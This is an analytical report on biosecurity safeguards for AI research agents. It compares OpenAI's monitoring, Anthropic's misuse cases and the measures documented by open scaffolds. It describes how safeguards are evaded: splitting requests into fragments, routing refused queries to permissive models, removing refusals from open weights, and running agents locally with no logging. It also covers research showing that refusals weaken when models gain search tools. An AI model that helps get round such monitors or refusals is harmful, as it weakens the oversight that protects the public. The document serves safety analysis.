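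One risk OpenAI acknowledges in the card is a patient attacker, who might ask for slightly more detail each time or collect individually harmless answers and combine them later. The reasoning monitor classifies individual responses, and it could correctly pass each of these as low-risk. Only a review of the whole account would show the pattern, and even that would miss questions asked through someone else's account or another company's model.

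OpenAI rates this risk as low because the agent did not significantly help novices in the company's quiz experiment. But each quiz lasted 60 minutes, so the experiment could not show how much the agent might help someone over several months.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that the risk is real. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a group that used Claude to develop malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the group divided the work into smaller tasks. Anthropic saw similar behaviour from a group in Yemen developing guided weapons, and its safeguards blocked many but not all of that group's requests.

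An attacker who asks a research agent only for fragments loses its main advantage, which is that it compiles many sources into one report. Compiling the fragments by hand takes time and judgement that a novice may not have. The attacker could instead give them to a second model, perhaps one that nobody monitors.

### What Anthropic's monitoring found

Until September 2026, the public had little evidence of how such safeguards worked against real users in biology. Anthropic's report covers accounts that Anthropic acted against between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no other company had published evidence of this kind about its own platform.

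The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. It banned the accounts and informed governments and other AI companies.

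The classifier blocked the original request as intended, but the platform's operator was back within days of the ban. The operator also changed the service so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. The chikungunya project continued despite the block and the ban, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how avian influenza adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all of it took place on two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited uplift, mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. If that estimate is right, the safeguards made a difference by preventing the researcher from using more capable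 models for this work.

The classifiers did not block the work in the other three cases. In one, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed the request because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. The other two cases involved the computer-aided design of toxins, mostly for medical purposes. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and new toxins fell outside that purpose.

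In one of the toxin projects, the researcher wrote progress reports with Claude for a national research programme and told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague. An automatic check on a single answer could easily miss the significance of this instruction, but a human investigator who reads the whole account can ask why a scientist would want a progress report to be vague.

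Even with the full conversations, Anthropic could not establish what the researchers intended. It describes them as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. In both toxin cases, the violation it cites for the bans is that the users were in regions where it doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic presented the cases as evidence of what people actually do, unlike laboratory-style evaluations, which it wrote give evidence of capability but can't show that anyone would use it for weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that limitation as applying to the cases themselves.

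The cases are also a poor guide to how common misuse is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and outsiders can't check them because it withheld the names of the institutions and countries. In a broader search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its report can't show how many people the monitoring missed.

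We can also infer little about biological misuse from the total number of bans. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but that figure covers every kind of violation. A banned user can also return with a new identity, as the first case shows.

Anthropic had to see the traffic to detect all of this. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to the company's models running on a closed system that it oversees. Some customers use services that keep no record of their conversations, and Anthropic found that people in the first case were still reaching Claude through such services after the bans. It now counts data retention among the conditions for offering advanced biology safely.

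### Access for vetted scientists

The doctoral student with the vaccine project needs a system that takes account of who she is. In July 2025, OpenAI was building a trusted access programme to do this for customers in biodefence and the life sciences. Approved users would get detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the system would still block help with weaponization. Before approving anyone, OpenAI would consider the intended use and the applicant's biosafety and security controls. Those controls matter because a stolen login would give an attacker the same detailed answers.

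By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had trusted access programmes, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Restrictions on other users had also grown. Anthropic's leading model, Claude Fable, passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A biologist who pays for Claude Fable but lacks special access therefore gets the weaker model for much of her work.

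Anthropic concludes from its five cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. It argues that a classifier can't reliably tell what a user intends in highly technical dual-use work, so however strictly it is set, it will either block useful research or allow some dangerous research. The three cases its classifiers let through support this argument. Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense now at the Council on Strategic Risks, reached a similar conclusion in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), and wants companies to limit these models to trusted researchers and keep them from scientists in Russia, China and North Korea.

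Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at an event on Claude and science in June that pharmaceutical firms already have protocols for handling dangerous biological material and that AI developers could build on them, The Irish Times reports. Vetting based on these protocols would suit large firms best, because a student or small laboratory may have a good reason for a request but no compliance department to vouch for them.

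Vetting can also miss the kind of user Anthropic described. Several were established scientists backed by credible institutions, and a check of their qualifications alone would probably have approved them. They might also have answered every question honestly. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them its purpose.

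## Which safeguards do open research agents document?

OpenAI and Anthropic can screen requests and ban users because they run the service themselves. Developers of open research agents usually publish a program that users download and run themselves. Any protection then has to come from the program, the language model it calls, or another company that handles part of the traffic.

The table shows what the developers of four open agents document, as of 7 October 2026. All four are scaffolds that work with a model of the user's choice. Hugging Face's *Open Deep Research* is the company's replica of OpenAI's agent. LangChain's *Open Deep Research* has the same name but different code, and comes from a company that makes tools for building agents. GPT Researcher is the developer assafelovic's project, and ByteDance's *DeerFlow* comes from the company behind TikTok. "None found" means that the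 documents in the first row describe no such measure. (A README is the introductory page of a code repository.)

| | Hugging Face | LangChain | GPT Researcher | DeerFlow 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | launch post, February 2025 | README, April 2026 | README, June 2026 | README, May 2026; guardrails document, undated |
| Default model | OpenAI's o1 at launch | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family | not named; setup asks for an OpenAI key | none; the user picks one |
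| Own model weights | no, scaffold only | no, scaffold only | no, scaffold only | no, scaffold only |
| Biological-risk test | none found | none found | none found | none found |
| Refusal training or test | none found | none found | none found | none found |
| Filter on queries or reports | none found | none found | none found | optional check on tool calls, off by default |
| Logging | none found | none found | optional | optional |
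| Abuse review | none found | none found | none found | none found |
| Use restriction | none found | none found; MIT licence | none found; Apache 2 licence | none found; MIT licence |

The o1 entry is based on a short news item, LatestLY's *Hugging Face Releases ‘Open Deep Research’ Agent As Open-Source* (2025). If the item is correct, the replica of OpenAI's agent initially used configuration A, with OpenAI's own model.

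The "none found" entries don't apply to trained agents such as Tongyi DeepResearch, DR Tulu, MiroThinker and AREX-2, which come with their own weights. How these agents respond to a dangerous request depends on the base model and on how further training affected its refusals. The scaffolds in the table still matter because users can plug in a newer model the day it comes out. ByteDance's setup examples already include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

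The developers test their agents for quality rather than safety. LangChain supplies software that grades reports on several dimensions from 0 to 1, and Hugging Face reported its agent's score on GAIA. One GAIA question asks which fruits in a 2008 painting were also on an ocean liner's breakfast menu in October 1949. Answering it requires combining facts from scattered sources, which is close to the skill that worries biosecurity specialists. A high score doesn't indicate what the agent would refuse to look up.

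The licences rule out few uses. LangChain's Open Deep Research and DeerFlow both use the MIT licence. According to VentureBeat, anyone can use, modify and build on DeerFlow commercially for free. GPT Researcher's disclaimer describes the project as experimental and shared "for academic purposes", but the Apache 2 licence it names doesn't limit use to academics.

Two of the projects, GPT Researcher and DeerFlow, offer logging as an aid to debugging. Both can send a record of every model call and tool call to LangSmith, LangChain's tracing service. The user decides whether to switch this on, and someone planning harm would leave it off.

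ByteDance documents security measures for DeerFlow at some length. DeerFlow can run the agent's commands inside an isolated container, and ByteDance warns in the README against exposing the agent to a network where strangers could find it and use it for attacks. Roucher (2026) explains in *smolagents 1.25.0* that the library under Hugging Face's agent also supports isolated execution. These measures protect the person who runs the agent from its mistakes and from intruders, but they don't protect against misuse by that person.

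### Filters that someone has to switch on

DeerFlow comes closest to having a content filter. Its *Guardrails* documentation describes an optional layer that checks every tool call against a policy before the call runs. The built-in version allows or blocks tools by name, so an operator could forbid the agent to run shell commands but still let it search the web. This version can't distinguish a search about wildflowers from a search about a pathogen, because both use the same tool.

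An operator can also write a custom check, which receives the tool's name and input and could use them to block some of the agent's search queries. It would miss anything the model writes directly in the chat, since that involves no tool call. DeerFlow's developers list 25 automated tests for the layer, which cover whether it allows calls, blocks them, and stops a call if the checker crashes. These tests don't require a definition of dangerous biology.

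NVIDIA documents a fuller system for its research agent, AI-Q. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails*, the software can examine text entering and leaving the agent, then pass it, rewrite it or replace it with a refusal. If an error stops the check on an incoming request, the user gets a refusal. An operator has to attach each filter to the part of the agent it should guard. NVIDIA's reference setup covers the overall workflow and the deep researcher when it runs in the background, but leaves the separate "shallow" researcher unguarded until someone adds a line to the configuration. The page gives no rules on biology, so the operator would have to supply them.

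Both systems suit an organisation that runs an agent for other people. A university could install DeerFlow for its staff, write a filter for search queries, keep the logs and act on what it found. This would cover some of what OpenAI does. The systems are less suited to a private user who runs the agent alone, because the person the filter is meant to stop is also the operator.

### The same layers in configurations A, B and C

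The next table shows what happens to ChatGPT agent's safeguards in the three configurations described earlier: an open scaffold with a proprietary model (A), an open scaffold with an open model on the user's hardware (B), and configuration B with the model's refusals removed (C). It assumes a private user who adds no filter.

| Layer | ChatGPT agent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological tests | OpenAI tested the agent | the provider's tests of its model, perhaps with other tools | the open model developer's tests, if any | as in B, but any refusal scores no longer apply |
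| Trained refusals | present | present | whatever the open model has | removed |
| Checks on prompts, tool calls and answers | OpenAI's monitors | the provider can check calls to its model | no operator | no operator |
| Record of searches | OpenAI | model provider and search company | search company | search company |
| Account review and bans | OpenAI | model provider and search company | search company | search company |
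| Repairs after release | reach all users | reach all users of the provider's model | reach only users who download them | reach only users who download them |
| Vetting of users | possible | possible | no operator | no operator |

In Configuration A, search requests and the text of opened pages pass through the provider's servers, so the provider could in principle monitor an open scaffold almost as closely as its own product.

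A model provider has less context when its model is used in an open agent. OpenAI knows that a ChatGPT agent session is one research task, whereas an open scaffold sends separate calls that the provider has to connect. LangChain's agent uses four models by default, all from OpenAI, to summarise pages, do the research, compress the findings and write the report. Users can configure each model separately, and if they choose models from different companies, each company handles only part of the work. DeerFlow's setup examples include OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. A provider reached through a gateway may know only the gateway's account and not the person behind it. Anthropic similarly had to trace researchers through a platform that resold access to Claude.

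The monitor scores in OpenAI's card also describe ChatGPT agent's traffic, so they are a poor guide to how well a provider catches dangerous requests from someone else's scaffold. Prompts from such a scaffold look different, and the model may be older and have different safeguards. The second column of the table therefore shows what a provider could do, which may be more than it does.

Moving from A to B removes the model provider. In GPT Researcher, this means changing one setting, the address to which the program sends its requests, and the README mentions local models as a reason to change it. The open model's trained refusals are then the only safeguard that acts on the user's request. The search company could still close the account, but it receives only the searches, not the user's question, the agent's reasoning or the report. Neither LangChain nor GPT Researcher documents any misuse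 monitoring by Tavily, the search service both use by default. GPT Researcher can also write reports from documents on the user's computer, and with a local model such a run need not involve any outside company.

OpenAI runs ChatGPT agent's model itself, so it could patch the agent against the universal attacks that testers found. If researchers found a similar weakness in an open model, its developer could publish a corrected version, but every copy already downloaded would keep the flaw.

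In configuration C, no part of the system refuses dangerous requests. The developer's tests of the model's knowledge remain informative, because removing refusals doesn't remove knowledge. Its refusal tests no longer apply, because they were run on the model before its refusals were removed.

Some open agents have an operator. LangChain runs a public demo of its agent, and Hugging Face offered one at launch. Either company could log requests or block users on its demo, but this would not affect people who run the same code themselves.

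### How closed agents compare

Commercial agents often have thin documentation too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 fields of public information for each of 30 agents. Only four had a system card for the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and 23 had no information on third-party testing.

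The sample favours large companies. The team used the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to find 95 candidates, then applied three sets of criteria. An agent had to plan and act with little supervision, which included making at least three tool calls on its own and being able to change things on a computer. It also needed some sign of influence: heavy search interest, 20,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least a billion dollars or had joined one of several industry commitments. Finally, it had to be public, general-purpose and usable without software engineering skills by 31 December 2025. The team selected 12 chat agents, 5 browser agents and 13 agents for business workflows.

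The AI Agent Index website lists none of the open research agents discussed here. It does list other products from ByteDance and Alibaba, which operate computers and phones. GPT Researcher may have been left out because the Index requires agents to work "off the shelf", and its users have to install Python and set up keys for two services. It was probably popular enough, with 27,439 GitHub stars by July 2026 according to the software directory Enterprise DNA. The Index therefore can't show how open research agents compare with others, but it does show how little documentation to expect from agent developers in general, including those with far more money.

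Openness is also a poor predictor of safety disclosure. Of the 30 agents, 23 are fully closed and 7 have an open scaffold. One of the seven is OpenAI's Codex, which has its own system card and documented third-party testing, although the models OpenAI runs in it are closed. Perplexity's deep research mode is closed and has the highest level of autonomy on the Index's scale, where the user only watches, but Perplexity has no agent-specific system card. Staufer and colleagues found third-party testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Manus and Moonshot AI disclosed the least, each with information in one of eight safety fields. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight.

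OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent is unusual, so comparing it with an open agent's README exaggerates the difference between proprietary and open agents. A fairer comparison is between the few well-documented products and nearly all other agents, proprietary or open.

The Index has weaknesses as a measure of biological safety. Its eight safety fields include sandboxing, capability benchmarks and rewards for finding bugs, so an agent can have entries in several of them without any work on biology. The count of four system cards excludes OpenAI's card for deep research, presumably because the Index treats that feature as part of ChatGPT. Some counts also conflict. One passage mentions two agent-specific system cards instead of four. The Index reports 23 agents without third-party testing and 3 with it, which leaves four unexplained. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety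 disclosures, study finds* gives 198 empty fields out of 1,350, while the paper gives 227. These errors are too small to change the general result.

### Undocumented and absent

Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" where they saw no public information and "none" only where they could confirm that a feature was missing. They didn't test the agents. A company may filter biological requests and never mention it, perhaps because a description would help people get around the filter. The Index relied on English and Chinese sources, and Staufer and colleagues warn that Chinese developers, who publish few safety frameworks, may comply without documenting it publicly.

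Outsiders can check an open scaffold's safeguards more fully than a proprietary agent's because they can read the code. The README alone may be incomplete. ByteDance, for instance, describes DeerFlow's guardrails in a separate file, so someone who read only the main page could easily conclude that DeerFlow had none. The "none found" entries for the other three scaffolds may likewise have missed safeguards, though a developer who had built a biological filter would have little reason to hide it from the people meant to configure it.

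If a program runs entirely on the user's computer, its developer has no accounts to ban and no traffic to review. Such a program therefore cannot have these safeguards, even undocumented ones.

A documented safeguard may not be active. DeerFlow's guardrails are off by default, and NVIDIA warns that a filter can appear in AI-Q's configuration without protecting anything.

An agent can have safeguards even if its scaffold has none. LangChain's default setup passes everything through OpenAI's models, so whatever refusals GPT-4.1 learned in training apply, though LangChain documents no test of them.

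### Why developers leave biology to the base model

Developers of open agents have reasonable grounds for publishing so little about safeguards. Many projects start small: Hugging Face gave itself 24 hours to build its replication, and GPT Researcher's README lists one author's email address for support. OpenAI needed several specialist organisations for its biological tests. A small team could not repeat that work, and trying might be unwise because writing good questions about biological weapons means handling dangerous information.

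Academic groups don't seem especially secretive either. The first edition of the Index, in 2024, included agents from a number of academic research groups, which Staufer and colleagues say replied at a high rate. For the 2025 edition, which concentrates on commercial products, 23% of the companies responded, and only four of the 30 agents received substantive comments.

A scaffold's developer can also argue that the scaffold contains no biological information. The agent gets its information about viruses from the model or the web, and the model's developer is better placed to test the model and train it to refuse. A filter in open code would add little protection against a determined user, who could delete it.

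This argument is strongest for refusals, which do carry over with the model, and weaker for capability. Hugging Face's agent scored 55% on GAIA when it wrote its actions as computer code, but 33% when the same setup wrote them in JSON, a common data format. If the scaffold alone can make that much difference, a test of the model in one scaffold may badly underestimate what it can do in another. ChatGPT agent's advantage over o3 on tasks that combine sources also suggests this. In the Cambridge announcement, Staufer similarly criticizes commercial developers, who in his view often document the language model but not the agent they built on it.

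Relying on the base model's safeguards also requires knowing which model is in use. ByteDance advertises DeerFlow as compatible with any model that uses OpenAI's interface format, and Hugging Face hoped its work would let anyone run such an agent at home "with their favorite models". Users may choose a model whose refusals someone has removed, so neither developer can guarantee that the model will refuse harmful requests.

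Lack of resources is a reasonable excuse for volunteers but not for ByteDance, which could run a published set of biology questions through DeerFlow with two or three popular models and report how often each one refused. This would be even easier for LangChain, because its default models and search tool are fixed and it already supplies software for running batches of test questions.

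## Would an open agent help where a proprietary one refuses?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated what they had done. CBS News reports that safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Claude Fable blocked the company's reverse engineering as a suspected attack, so it used open-weight models for part of the investigation.

An attacker seeking biological help would need the kind of model Hugging Face found, one that gives the help and gets it right. Open agents lack most of OpenAI's safeguards, but this adds little danger if the underlying model still refuses or gets the biology wrong. The evidence about refusals is much better than the evidence about accuracy.

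### Refusals become rarer when a model can search

Developers usually measure refusals on a model that answers questions directly. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how search access affects a model's refusals. They used GPT-4o-mini, a proprietary OpenAI model, and four small open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each model received the same requests alone and then inside three simple agents, one that could search Wikipedia and two that could search the open web. The agents could decide whether to search. The team also tested copies of the four open models with their refusals removed and no search tool.

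The requests came from four benchmarks, two on stereotypes and discrimination and two on harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests refused on SafeArena, a benchmark of harmful tasks for web agents. The table includes one of the two web agents, with and without added instructions to consider safety.

| Model | No search | Wikipedia agent | Web agent | Web agent with safety instructions | No search, refusals removed |
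|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 62 | 67 | 65 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82 | 65 | 62 | 79 | 58 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 88 | 63 | 61 | 79 | 24 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 57 | 57 | 55 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 68 | 57 | 73 | not tested |

The five models refused an average of 84% of requests without search, 63% with Wikipedia and 61% with the web. On XSTest, the other harm benchmark, the refusal rate fell from 97% to 78% with the same web agent. Some of the drops for individual models could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini's drop from 75% to 68% with Wikipedia is within the margin of error, but its drop to 57% with the web is not.

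The safety instructions told the agent to consider ethical and legal problems before each search and to check its answer afterwards. They raised the web agent's average on SafeArena to 70%, which recovered less than half of the loss.

In Yu and colleagues' results, every open model refused least often on both harm benchmarks when its refusals had been removed. Search also weakened refusals, but by less. They claim in their abstract that agents built on aligned models often behave less safely than uncensored models without search. This holds for several models on the stereotype questions, but mostly not for the harmful requests, which are closer to biological misuse.

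The team then varied how much the Llama-based Wikipedia agent read. A single query that returned one document caused most of the fall in refusals. Four rounds of searching, with ten documents per round, lowered the refusal rate only slightly more. When the team raised the share of relevant documents among the top five results from 17% to 50%, the agent's safety scores stayed about the same or improved slightly. So a deep research agent that opens hundreds of pages may not be much more compliant than one that opens a single page, although the team did not run an agent for that long.

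These figures come from small models and English requests, and no benchmark was specifically about biology. Larger versions of Gemma, up to 27 billion parameters, behaved more safely overall but also got worse as agents. A language model graded the responses, though its refusal labels agreed well with human judgement on a sample of 50 (κ = 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

A lost refusal also does not always lead to a harmful answer. The same grader scored each response for safety from 1 to 5. Assuming a refusal earns a 5, the average score on XSTest would have dropped by about 0.8 points if every lost refusal had become the worst possible answer. It dropped by about 0.3, so many of the new answers must have been fairly harmless. On SafeArena, the same calculation gives 0.9 points and the actual drop was 0.7, which suggests that most of the lost refusals there became bad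 answers.

### Why ordinary-looking steps may not trigger a refusal

Refusal training mostly uses examples of requests that the model should decline. A research agent may receive such a request only once, at the start.

In a chat, the doctoral student who wants a detailed protocol for growing a virus names the virus and asks for the protocol in one sentence. An agent turns that sentence into a plan and a series of searches, and later has the model summarise a paper or compare two sets of results. Each of these tasks looks like everyday academic work. By the time the agent writes its report, most of the model's input is journal text and notes, along with an instruction to combine them.

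The scaffold can make the original request even harder to see. When a run gets long, some scaffolds replace the history with a summary that may leave out the user's exact words. LangChain's agent can use one model to summarise pages and another to write the report, so the summarising model may receive a page without the question that led to it.

Yu and colleagues found fewer refusals when they added steps. If each step were an independent chance to refuse, longer runs would be more likely to include a refusal. With a 10% chance per step, 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or more than 98%, of 40-step runs would include at least one. The model therefore probably doesn't treat most of the steps as requests that it might need to refuse.

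Yu and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text may shift the model's task from judging a request to summarising information, or that the agent's instructions to search and answer may outweigh its safety training. Their main comparison can't separate these causes, because giving a model a search tool changes both its instructions and what it reads. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model, using a score for how strongly its internal activity resembles a refusal. The title suggests that the cause is tool specifications, the descriptions of available tools that a scaffold adds to the model's input. If these descriptions alone can weaken a refusal, the agent could become less likely to refuse before it opens any page.

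*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), a study of web retrieval, found that the harmful material in its agents' responses came from the model, not the retrieved page, so blocking hazardous websites would leave part of the problem in place. The finding also makes the biology tests of OpenAI's deep research harder to interpret. Browsing added only a few points in those tests, but search may add little to the information a model already has and still make it more likely to provide that information.

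A cyber test shows how much a refusal rate can depend on the kind of task. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 single requests that stated a malicious purpose. It refused none of ten long tasks that involved building working exploits, with up to 300 turns each. CAISI explains that the long tasks had no openly malicious framing, so the number of steps may not have been the cause. But someone who asks a research agent for a literature review does not need to state a malicious purpose either.

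Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep research brings deeper harm* that deep research agents can produce dangerous reports, including in biosecurity, in cases where the same language models would refuse on their own.

Developers can train agents to respond more safely. OpenAI trained and tested ChatGPT agent's model as an agent, and the model responded safely to most hard biology prompts even without its monitors. Someone who puts a proprietary chat model into an open scaffold, as in configuration A, can't assume that the model will refuse as reliably.

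### How open models respond to questions about biology

SecureBio, which also tested OpenAI's agents, has built a benchmark for refusals in biology, described in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Fifteen specialists with PhD-level expertise wrote its 542 prompts, which were checked in three rounds. Of these, 249 are requests for information so dangerous that a model should refuse everyone, and 149 cover dual-use research that a model should explain only to verified scientists. The other 144 are harmless, though some come close to risky subjects.

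SecureBio ran the benchmark on 52 models from ten developers. The most cautious model refused almost all of the 398 dangerous and dual-use prompts, and the least cautious refused under 10%. The best open-weight model refused less than half.

The open model refused fewer than half of the 398 prompts, which is at most 198. Even if all of those refusals fell among the 249 most dangerous prompts, the model would still have answered at least 51 of them. It therefore can't have refused all the most dangerous prompts and answered only the dual-use ones, which would have been fairly reassuring.

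The strictest models refused more of the harmless questions, but mostly those close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous. Every model answered at least 75% of the harmless set, and many answered all of it. Open developers could therefore make their models refuse many more of the dangerous requests without making them useless to biologists.

Proprietary models refuse more dangerous prompts partly because of software outside the weights. Over three months, while SecureBio was finishing its work, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% because Google had added refusals to the API. Its answers to harmless questions did not change. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less strict over the same period. An open model run on a private computer lacks this software. The comparison between proprietary and open models therefore shows what a user would encounter, but it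 makes open developers' refusal training look weaker than it is.

CAISI reached a similar result with a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models tested, but far more than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and tested the American models with their public safeguards. Publicly available jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

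SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In CAISI's tests, however, GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests. The results most likely differ because the tasks did. Dual-use tasks have legitimate purposes by definition, and GLM-5.2 also refused none of CAISI's long tasks, which had no openly malicious framing. SaferAI's result therefore doesn't show that GLM-5.2 will answer any request.

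In cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, reports that its evaluations of recent open-weight models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards".

All these results concern models with their refusals still in place, as in configuration B, but a user can also remove the refusals. RAND, an American research organisation, tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. Steph Guerra, who led the work, calls it "pretty trivial" and says it is within reach of many capable actors. Some users would not need to do it themselves, because others have already published altered copies, which Yu and colleagues used. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

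A refusal in an open model can still stop someone who tries once and gives up, or who doesn't know that altered versions exist. It gives little protection against someone prepared to spend weeks on the project, the kind of attacker OpenAI planned for.

People do switch models when one refuses. In the chikungunya case that Anthropic described, when Claude would refuse a question, the platform's operator sent it to another company's more permissive model. Those companies ran their models as services and could still have noticed the questions, whereas no outside company would have seen them if the operator had used a downloaded model.

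### How far behind are the open models?

SecureBio estimates that open models trail closed ones by around four months in general capability. CAISI's comparison suggests a slightly longer gap, since it rates GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. AISI's lag figures cover only cyber. SaferAI's evaluation is more specific to this question. It placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks.

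A single figure in months does not show the large differences between kinds of work. The next table gives some of CAISI's scores as percentages. For these tests, CAISI used versions of the proprietary models without their outer safeguards so that refusals would not lower the scores.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
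| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science, multiple choice | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience | olympiad problems in science, short answers | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| PortBench | rewriting a whole program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on the multiple-choice questions. It scores little more than half as high as GPT-5.5 on PortBench, which requires long work where early mistakes cause later ones. Deep research is also long work, and open models clearly trailed proprietary ones on DRBench Pro's reports, though that comparison left out the strongest open models.

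This may explain why RAND and CAISI seem to disagree. Guerra calls the open models in RAND's study "quite comparable" to frontier models in capability, while CAISI writes that GLM-5.2 lags behind the American frontier. Both can be right if RAND's tests were more like questions than long projects.

An open model comparable to frontier models is not dangerous on that account if frontier models themselves lack dangerous capabilities. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says that AI capabilities in biology are advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution, which is compatible with her view.

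SecureBio argues that even the strictest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. This argument is persuasive for tasks that open models can already do, but weaker for those that only the newest proprietary models can do, where safeguards may delay misuse by some months. In Anthropic's avian influenza case, for example, safeguards limited the researcher to two of the company's weakest models. But an open model four to six months behind the frontier is much stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025, so the same researcher could now get more help by downloading one.

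### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser.

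The design suits evaluations of open-weight models well. A refusal score is irrelevant once someone removes the refusals, and a capability score for the released version could be too low if an attacker can train the model further. Wallace and colleagues therefore tested something close to configuration C, with specialised training added. They also gave the model a browser, which makes the result relevant to research agents.

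OpenAI compared an altered version of gpt-oss with open and closed models on its tests for severe risks. The altered version performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High level for biology. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability but did not substantially advance it. OpenAI cited these results as one reason for releasing gpt-oss.

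The comparison with o3 matters because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent a few weeks earlier and treated it as High. If the altered gpt-oss had matched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI would have had to explain how it could release such a model when most of the required safeguards can't be enforced once others have the weights. The altered model fell short of o3, so OpenAI avoided that difficulty. The result also depends on how hard Wallace and colleagues tried. OpenAI has far more expertise and computing power than most attackers, but a later team with a better scaffold or training data might get more capability from the same weights.

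The finding about gpt-oss may well still be right, but it can't be extended to newer open models. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 at about the same overall level as GPT-5.2, which came out eight months after o3. AREX-2 easily beats OpenAI's original o3-based deep research on BrowseComp. Neither result is a biology score, so only a new test could show whether these models exceed o3 on threat creation. But the results do make it unsafe to assume that the models fall below it.

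Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points to a further weakness in the comparison with other open models, which it calls a "moving target". If each developer shows only that its model is just slightly more dangerous than the last open release, a series of acceptable steps can add up to a large increase in danger. OpenAI made almost the same argument when it rated ChatGPT agent High. Its test of gpt-oss partly avoids the problem by also comparing the model with o3, which doesn't change, but a developer that compared its model only with other open models would have no such limit.

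Few developers have copied even that. According to Transformer, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and checked whether 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 met them. One family met all four, and most met none.

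Incentives favour testing capability over testing safety. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point observes that capability leaderboards are public and update within hours of a release, whereas developers measure safety privately against their own standards. CAISI and SecureBio, which are outside the companies, now publish some safety results, but these mainly cover whether a model answers.

### A willing answer can still be wrong

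CAISI scores biology answers by the share of responses that fully comply with the request and by the percentage of relevant keywords in each response. CAISI says the benchmark assesses "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a protocol with the right terms but the wrong temperatures would score well. SecureBio records refusals and plans to add scores for the quality of the answers.

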